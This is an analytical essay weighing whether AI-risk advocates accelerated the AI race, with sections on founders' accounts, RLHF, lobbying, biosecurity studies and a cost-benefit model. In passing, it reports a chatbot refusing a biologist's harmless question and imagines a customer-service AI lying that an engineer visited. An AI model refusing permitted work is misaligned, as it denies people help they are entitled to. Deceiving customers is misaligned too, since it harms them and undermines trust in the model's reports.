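Anthropic's split from OpenAI may have sped up the race less than OpenAI's founding did. If Amodei's group had stayed, they would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI. Their departure created another competitor with its own investors and chips, but Anthropic showed some restraint at first. Ngo gives it credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

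### How far to trust the founders

In February 2023, Altman made the most quoted claim about Yudkowsky's influence when he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, but he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, one of his fiercest critics, by holding him responsible for the work he was criticising. The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" to accelerate AI is also hard to believe, since the researchers who invented the technology did a lot to accelerate it themselves.

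There are other reasons to doubt Altman's word. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two former board members described concerns about his truthfulness at the trial in spring 2026. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said she did not believe Altman when he told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review.

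Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. He also claimed to have come up with the idea for the company. In the released emails, however, Altman proposes the project and Musk answers, "Probably worth a conversation". They may have discussed it earlier, but the emails don't support Musk's account.

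The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The jury did not decide whose story was true. Each side accused the other of commercial motives, and both men run companies that would benefit from a flattering version of events.

The emails are better evidence than anything the founders said in court, because they were written before the lawsuit. They are still not neutral, because Altman wanted Musk's money and help and so had a reason to write about Musk's main worry. But the two men probably did want to stop Google from controlling AI, since they still agree on this after falling out badly.

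### Public warnings and private connections

Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel was a favour between acquaintances, and Altman's proposal to Musk was a private email. Both could have happened without any open letters. The argument that advocates sped up the race is therefore largely about their friendships and money, whereas they influenced law mostly by campaigning and advising officials.

Public warnings played some part, because Musk and Altman had both read one before they started an AI company. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015, three months before his email to Musk. The book might not have persuaded either man.

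The effect of public warnings is sometimes hard to separate from the effect of bringing people together. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico produced the institute's first open letter and also brought Musk together with leading AI researchers. One reader who commented on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024) called the conference counterproductive because OpenAI was founded there. That is too strong, since Altman did not propose the project to Musk until May of that year.

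The advocates funded the companies early, when money was scarce. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Both sums were small compared with the $10 billion investment from Microsoft that OpenAI was discussing in late 2022. Removing these funders would therefore have mattered most in the companies' first years, because by 2023 other investors were eager to invest. The pause letter and extinction statement came too late to have inspired the founding of any of the three companies.

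### Would language models have come later?

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Alec Radford of OpenAI then trained one on large amounts of ordinary text before adapting it to particular tasks. Neither step had anything to do with AI safety, and Radford would presumably have worked somewhere else if OpenAI had not existed.

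The willingness to spend so much on making models bigger would have been missing. DeepMind underrated this approach in about 2019, and Google did not pursue it aggressively at first. The journalist Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have started the race to build such huge models. Ngo disagrees because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a model that only one reckless company would pay for in 2020 becomes an ordinary research project a few years later.

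A simple calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose that one company will spend several times as much on a model as anyone else, that nobody else raises their budget, and that the cost of training the same model falls by a constant factor each year. Then:

delay in years = log(spending ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company spends 10 times as much as its rivals and the cost halves every year. The delay without the company would then be log 10 ÷ log 2, or about 3.3 years. If the cost instead fell to a third every year, the delay would be about 2.1 years. Rivals might raise their budgets, which would shorten the delay. But the company's research also helped to cut costs, so without it they might have fallen more slowly, which would lengthen the delay. A delay of one to four years seems more reasonable than a few weeks or several decades.

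### Manheim's history without the warnings

The policy researcher David Manheim imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell never worried about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. In that world, researchers still invent the transformer. Google, Microsoft and others quietly begin selling language models as a dull business tool in 2021, but nobody talks about general intelligence or spends huge sums on larger models.

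Progress is slower for years. In 2025, companies train models with only as much computing as OpenAI actually used for GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022. Models as large as GPT-4 follow in 2026, three years late. But by then chips are plentiful, and training a model that size costs a few million dollars instead of more than a hundred million. Once companies notice how well bigger models work, they can scale up very quickly, and by 2028 they have made up most of the lost time.

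Suppose nobody had spent the previous twenty years arguing that advanced AI might deceive people deliberately. If a telephone company's AI customer service agent learned to close complaints by falsely telling people that an engineer had visited, the company would apologise and software firms would sell better monitoring tools. AI developers would treat each failure as a fault to patch, without asking whether a stronger system might deceive them on purpose.

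Manheim says his story is not evidence. He wrote it to challenge another imaginary history, in which removing the advocates gives everyone more time to make AI safe. The extra time would help only if someone used it for that purpose. His story also separates two effects that people often combine, since the advocates may have made AI arrive sooner and also made its developers more careful. A critic who counts only the first effect omits a possible benefit of the warnings.

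The late surge in AI development is the least convincing part of Manheim's story. Manheim assumes that the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic. This removes a major bottleneck, but it has little to do with whether Yudkowsky warned anyone about AI. A counterfactual should usually change as little history as possible, so ASML should keep its monopoly. The surge would then be slower, and the advocates would look worse.

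One of Manheim's readers thought the world would have looked much the same without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because science fiction and better computers would have attracted ambitious people to AI anyway. This reader guessed that AI progress by 2025 would have been six months to a year behind. But technologies can stall for longer than that when investors lose interest, as solar power did in the 1980s.

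### Training models on human feedback

Safety researchers may also have sped up AI development through their own inventions. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

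Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF for language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wanted a basic way of getting AI to do what people want, so that researchers could find out where it failed and work on harder problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends this work. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that commercial researchers would have adopted RLHF anyway as models improved.

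In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

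Habryka and Christiano's disagreement narrowed once they compared totals. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the $10 billion he thought ChatGPT had attracted was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI as other AI spending, which would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

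Some evidence supports Habryka on the importance of RLHF. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. But the same kind of people had supplied the feedback, so the small model may have learned their particular tastes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for threatening and arguing with users. It apparently did not use RLHF at first, but outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

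Hassabis has said that RLHF was necessary to make a real chatbot, but he was comparing models trained with RLHF to raw models, while Christiano's claim is about models trained to imitate good conversations.

Christiano also expected that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too. Judging Christiano's own career means assuming that Schulman would still have done his work, but we may have to imagine the absence of both men's work to judge the whole movement.

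Ngo found the same pattern across the industry. Researchers justified speeding up AI by saying that someone else would do it, when the likeliest someone else was another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. Like the two marksmen, each could truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little. The published guesses about delay vary so much partly because they remove different amounts of history:

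| What is missing | Guess at the delay | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and anyone like them | 6–12 months by 2025 | One of Manheim's readers |
| The whole movement and all three companies | About 3 years at first, but little by 2028 | Manheim |

### What people in the field think

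*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, compared the three companies to oil companies founded by people very worried about climate change. Adam Gleave, who leads the research institute that published the study, said the community's record had quite possibly been harmful to the world.

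Another participant thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because releasing ChatGPT got governments' attention while models were still fairly weak. If he is right, some of the regulation that followed ChatGPT should be credited to the advocates, since they helped start OpenAI.

The other twelve interviewees did not necessarily disagree with the five critics, since the interviews were loosely structured and not everyone discussed the companies. The question also invited criticism, and the participants were not chosen to represent the field. But several of the critics had spent years working on AI safety and had reason to hope that work had helped, so their doubts deserve more weight than the same doubts from an opponent.

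Ngo criticizes the researchers' honesty more harshly than the results. He thinks many of them started with work that was exciting, well paid or close to power, and then found reasons why it would make AI safer. One popular reason was the "overhang" argument that if progress stops while computers keep improving, it may later resume in a sudden and dangerous jump, so steady progress now is safer. Altman used this argument to support developing better algorithms quickly. Ngo stopped believing him when he learned that Altman also planned to raise vast sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing that was supposed to be the danger.

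Even so, Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Samuel Marks, who ran Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, accepted many of Ngo's examples but wanted a fuller count of the benefits. Marks thinks AI built from language models is safer than what might have come instead, partly because they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Before Irving arrived, for example, DeepMind's small AGI team was training agents in a virtual world where they could hunt and eat one another.

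## Lost credibility, political backlash and other costs of alarm

Speeding up the AI race is the most serious harm that critics attribute to AI risk advocates, but they also describe others. A warning that seems exaggerated can make officials distrust the next one. Warnings can also provoke organised opposition, give companies a way to influence the rules, or frighten somebody into violence. These harms come from the warnings themselves, whether or not the danger is real. The cost of obeying a law is separate, since a government can regulate AI without anyone having predicted a catastrophe.

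### Warnings about AI-made pathogens

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, explains how advocates can lose credibility. He works at KIRA, an AI policy think tank, and thinks there is strong evidence that the risks are real. He argues that strict rules for future models need a vivid justification. Policy groups usually hedged their claims, but the hedges disappeared in short meetings and news reports, and politicians remembered the frightening scenarios.

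Advocates often used pathogens designed with AI as an example because they made the risk easy to picture. Some decision-makers came to think the danger was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models were of limited help to a bioterrorist, the advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility. Leicht doesn't name anyone who stopped listening, so the size of the loss is hard to judge, but he largely agrees with these advocates and had little reason to invent their failure.

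The evidence since he wrote has been mixed. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported a test of how well people and models could troubleshoot virology experiments. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. The Center for AI Safety helped design the test.

A laboratory trial that summer had much less alarming results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Half could use the leading chatbots, with some safety filters turned off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Experts and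 experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

Too few people finished for the trial to show whether chatbots helped. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the ratio the forecasters had expected, 2.25 (27/12), so although they were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, they may have been right about how much the chatbots would help.

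*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed one of the tasks, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original records suggested that 56 people with chatbots had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, had then managed the practical work. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the chatbots, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The analysts came from the think tank RAND and from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, so they may be inclined to expect the worst, but anyone with the notebooks could repeat their count.

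Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, is less worried, because an attacker must complete many practical steps in a row. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance of passing each, the chance of passing them all is under 1 per cent. If AI raised the chance for two of those steps to 90 per cent, the total would be about 2.5 per cent, which is still low but three times as high. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills.

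The pathogen warnings of 2023 and 2024 went beyond the evidence available at the time, but they may turn out to be right about later models. Governments have not stopped listening to such warnings. In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Britain might have funded it even without the warnings, because it had recently been through a pandemic.

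Advocates are still risking their reputations in the same way. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said his group was anticipating "potentially" either another hack like the one at Hugging Face or a large bioweapon incident within a year. If neither has happened by the autumn of 2027, people will probably remember the bioweapon warning but forget that he qualified it.

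Advocates can also lose credibility by talking about subjects they don't understand. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post by someone who fears extinction, describes a campaign group's page claiming that criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. The writer thought any security expert would dismiss this, and persuaded the group to change it. The claim would probably sound less foolish after the events of 2026, and the writer has since partly changed their mind about the post.

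Groups that kept quiet would have kept their credibility but gained little influence. Leicht makes a fairer comparison, with a campaign he thinks advocates should have run. They would have spent 2023 and 2024 building up government model-testing institutes, which met little opposition, and left most binding rules for later. But Britain created its institute amid the vivid warnings he regrets, and ministers might not have funded one after a calmer campaign.

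### Would the industry have fought any regulation?

Leicht also expected a political backlash. Rules about future dangers impose burdens immediately, while any benefit comes years later and may be invisible. He thought the opponents of California's SB 1047 had got to know one another through that fight and would organise faster next time.

In August 2025, technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Its leaders said they were responding to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", as Fortune (2025) reported. One of its aims was to counter "doomer" voices, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

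The words of Leading the Future's founders are good evidence that the advocates helped to provoke them. But attacking "doomers" is also a better way to raise money than attacking people who want job applicants treated fairly, and the industry might have wanted such a network anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* notes that the founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry uses against regulation. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, although nobody had been warning that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction.

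The laws that the industry and the federal government have attacked point the same way.

| Measure | Main subject | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Discrimination by algorithms | A presidential order, and lawsuits by Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department | Colorado replaced it with a weaker law |
| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | AI in general | A technology trade group asked for a veto | The governor signed it |
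| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Leading the Future campaigned against its main sponsor | He lost, but the law remains |
| New state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Frontier AI | A bill in Congress would have banned them | A sponsor now wants stronger state laws to survive |

Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Its main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which he thought might "force AI models to produce false results", according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). That law had almost nothing to do with extinction. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure rules and limits for uses of AI that could lead to discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had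 ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, as a privacy group complained in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, is better evidence of a backlash against the advocates in particular. It would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But its sponsors also proposed one national law for frontier developers, so they accepted much of the advocates' case. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

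Any serious regulation of AI would very probably have met opposition. The advocates influenced which politicians opponents attacked, and perhaps how soon the opposition began.

### What the opposition achieved

The biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and counts Amodei among its donors, spent $15 million for him. He lost anyway, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other legislators will have noticed that sponsoring a frontier AI law can draw heavy spending against them and end in defeat.

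The victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another prominent donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. A week before the November elections, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He attributed this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

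Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so these results don't show which network was more persuasive. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. In the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

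The fight was expensive for the advocates, though. Public First spent more than $63 million, about 35 times as much as the three published Open Philanthropy grants for interpretability research at Northeastern University. Some of that money might otherwise have paid for research.

The reaction to Amodei's essay in September 2026 was loud, but many of those who reacted were already opponents. dossier.today, a site hostile to the advocates, says their campaign "awakened a sleeping giant". It reports that Vice President Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears "made up". Vance had dismissed safety worries in Paris the year before, so he can't have been a new opponent. Huang had a commercial reason to object, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

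Leicht doubted in 2024 that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety laws by 2028 much more likely. He was right to worry about Biden's order, which Trump soon revoked, but he was too pessimistic about the states. California passed a frontier AI law within ten months, and New York and Illinois followed. He also assumed that there would be clear warning shots before AI became extremely dangerous, and the break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this.

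### Regulatory capture

Critics accuse AI companies of using safety to escape regulation, and also of using it to get regulation that keeps competitors out.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the first accusation. It starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that companies can use technology to reduce the burden the law places on them. The designers of early file-sharing networks, for example, tried to build them so that copyright law would not apply. Yew and Judge think AI companies instead use safety tests to influence laws that do not exist yet. When California was considering SB 1047, Amodei argued that the "nascency" of such testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Because the companies design many of the tests, they also look like the natural authorities on safety, and voluntary standards seem sufficient.

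The history of SB 53 fits this account fairly well, because the law largely turned the biggest companies' own safety frameworks into a legal requirement. But Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped, so the companies' influence had limits.

dossier.today makes the second accusation. It calls Amodei's proposal a plan for a cartel, in which small competitors could not afford to comply with the rules. If that were the aim, one would expect laws that are hard on small companies. SB 53 saves its strictest duties for the biggest developers, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Brockman also gave $25 million to a network that opposes strict rules, which would be an odd way to obtain them. The accusation is more plausible for the licences that Altman requested in 2023, because a licence can keep newcomers out, but Congress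 did not create them.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, argues that all such theories are false. He first points to experts who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that several people gave up a great deal of money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it.

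Alexander also shows that the company heads had these fears before they ran companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about how to deal with the danger from superintelligence. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could be made to cooperate. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so he could hardly have been planning to protect its market share.

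This is a convincing defence of Amodei's sincerity, but it doesn't answer Yew and Judge, who ask what safety work does for companies, not whether anyone is lying. A sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit the company. Alexander's examples are also all people who became worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company and is not worried, as Alexander acknowledges.

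Companies would have tried to influence the rules even if nobody had warned about extinction. Yew and Judge cite earlier research on 2018, when scandals led to talk of regulation and AI companies turned the discussion towards voluntary principles on bias and fairness. Without the warnings of catastrophe, companies could have kept making their case in terms of ethics. But the warnings may have made them more persuasive, because a politician who fears a superintelligence is likely to want advice from the few people who know how to build one.

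### The attack on Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about death, destiny and the risk of extinction from AI. He had also reportedly used a name taken from a fictional crusade against thinking machines to post 34 messages over about two years in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

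If the allegations are true, fear of AI was very likely part of his motive. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that hurting them is the lesser evil. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", but any campaign group would say so, whatever its members thought. The 34 messages would be better evidence of whether the group had missed a threat or had only hosted a stranger's ordinary posts.

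Many of the people on social media who celebrated the petrol bomb attack were not AI risk advocates. Transformer compares them to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive in 2024, whose hatred of a chief executive had nothing to do with AI. Within two days of the attack, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Altman might therefore have been in danger even without the warnings about AI risk, though perhaps not from the petrol bomb suspect.

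Transformer calls the attack a possibly foreseeable result of frightening people before giving them anything useful to do, and says a broader political movement would give their anger an outlet. That may be right, but large movements have violent members too. New Humanist mentions the environmental movement, which has had saboteurs for decades.

Fear can do damage without leading to violence. New Humanist raises the concern that frightened democracies will grant emergency powers and keep them, and objects that no legislature voted to create the British or American AI safety institutes. Because the institutes could only give advice, creating them without a vote did little harm to democracy. American officials used power more seriously in 2026, when they suspended two Anthropic models through export controls, but they were reacting to what the models could do.

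There is much less evidence about private distress. Polls ask whether people are concerned about extinction, but people can be concerned without being distressed. The Zurich experiments showed that headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's power to cause a catastrophe, but those estimates can rise without people becoming more anxious. A better study would measure anxiety before and after people read such headlines, then again a few weeks later. Some of the distress would still be useful, since many of the people new to interpretability research changed careers because they feared AI.

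### What the rules and precautions cost

Regulation causes compliance costs and product delays, which can be attributed to the warnings only to the extent that they caused or strengthened the rules. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That estimate covers state AI laws as a whole.

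This figure is almost useless as a measure of the cost of AI risk advocacy. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, and states passed 131 of them in 2025. When he made the estimate, governors had signed only one of the three state frontier laws, California's SB 53.

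The group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state laws are especially hard on small businesses. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was online age checks, which the advocates did not ask for. A useful estimate of what the frontier laws cost would add up spending on staff, reports and audits at the few companies they cover, then subtract what those companies were already spending on voluntary frameworks. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would probably be the largest new cost.

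Companies also take precautions that no law requires. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Advocates had been urging them to take this danger seriously, but a company that might have to defend itself in court after an attack has its own reasons to be careful.

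These safeguards sometimes block legitimate research. In September 2026 a biologist asked several models about a method for removing human cells from patients' samples so that laboratories can identify an infection (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's previous model answered, as did every open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the comparison. The test used only one question, and a colleague of the biologist graded the answers. But the refusal would not have stopped a determined criminal, because a Chinese open-weight model gave one of the two best answers for five cents.

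## Weighing the benefits against the costs

Fears about AI can do harm, as when a chatbot refuses to answer a biologist's harmless question, but a country probably benefits from starting to test frontier models a few years sooner. Weighing such gains against losses requires estimating how much of each the warnings caused, then expressing both in the same units. Economists usually use money, though years of life would also work.

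### The sum

If something might not have existed without the warnings, its contribution is the change in its probability multiplied by its value. If it merely came sooner, its contribution is the number of years gained multiplied by the value of having it for a year. The costs work the same way:

net value = sum of (change in probability × value) + sum of (years gained × yearly value) − costs

If the warnings changed the wording of a law, the benefit is the difference in value between the new version and the old one. The estimate should use the full counterfactual change, not a Shapley share, because the question is what would be missing without the warnings.

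The value of a small fall in the risk of catastrophe is the hardest to estimate. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a method. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which implies that avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to the average person. For a country of 300 million people, a one-in-a-million fall in the chance that everyone dies is therefore worth $3 billion.

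### An invented example

Apart from that $3 billion, every number in this example is made up. Suppose the warnings had three effects:

- They raised the chance of a law on reporting AI incidents by 40 percentage points. The law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 in a million and costs companies $10 billion.
- They brought interpretability research forward by two years. Each year lowers the risk by 3 in a million and makes products better by $2 billion.
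- They brought advanced AI forward by six months. Each lost year raises the risk by 8 in a million and does $34 billion of other damage, because workers, schools and security teams have less time to prepare.

| Effect of the warnings | Change in risk | Value of that change | Other effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −8 in a million | +$24bn | −$4bn | +$20bn |
| Research | −6 in a million | +$18bn | +$4bn | +$22bn |
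| Earlier AI | +4 in a million | −$12bn | −$17bn | −$29bn |
| All three | −10 in a million | +$30bn | −$17bn | +$13bn |

The benefits of the warnings exceed their costs by $13 billion. The next table shows the result of halving one benefit or doubling one cost at a time, with everything else unchanged.

| Input | Original | Changed to | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the law's probability | 40 points | 20 points | +$3bn |
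| Law's effect on risk | 20 in a million | 10 in a million | +$1bn |
| Law's cost to companies | $10bn | $20bn | +$9bn |
| Research head start | 2 years | 1 year | +$2bn |
| Value of a one-in-a-million fall in risk | $3bn | $1.5bn | −$2bn |
| How much sooner AI arrives | 6 months | 12 months | −$16bn |
| Other damage from each lost year | $34bn | $68bn | −$4bn |

The only inputs that can turn the total negative are the value of a small fall in risk and the two inputs for acceleration, which are also the inputs people disagree about most. Published guesses about how much the advocates sped up AI range from a few days to about three years. In this analysis, the warnings break even if the advocates sped up AI by about nine months. At three years, the warnings would have done $132 billion of net harm.

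If the warnings brought AI forward by more than 21 months, the added danger would outweigh the reduction in risk from the law and the research, and the warnings would have raised the risk of catastrophe overall. Readers who place a higher value on preventing catastrophe would then judge the advocates more harshly.

### Where the sum breaks down

The example treats every year as equally valuable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the value of extra time depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to let the last stage of AI development take no more than 30 months. Keeping the first promise requires researchers to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes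 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If the research is half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months, and the regulator must break one of the promises.

Using the time well could bring large benefits. One of Gan's policies cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, while customers give up 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. But Gan took the main inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so these figures are only illustrative.

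The harm the advocates did by speeding up AI also depends on which years were lost. If they moved the whole history of AI earlier without shortening its last stage, the lost years were ones when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. But if they made the last stage more of a race, researchers lost the most useful months.

The probabilities are even harder to estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

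The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates changes how much spending Jones's formula justifies. His basic scenario has a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of it avoidable, and the best response is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year on reducing it. When he varied his inputs one at a time, as in the example above, the answer stayed above 5 per cent. But if the experts' 3 per cent is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, and the best level of spending falls to about 5 per cent of national income. The superforecasters' figure comes to 0.05 per cent a decade, and the best level of spending is then zero.

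*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should ignore both numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no theory predicts when it would. A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either. If one forecaster were perfect and another were identical except for never giving any event less than a 1 per cent chance, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

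AI as Normal Technology recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the invented example, the research passes this test, because its product improvements are worth $4 billion even if the fall in risk is worth nothing. The law fails, because it would cost $4 billion and bring no benefit. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so a government should check that its policies would help in that case too. The reader is right, and a purely voluntary approach is more likely to fail this second test than the first.

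### False alarms and missed dangers

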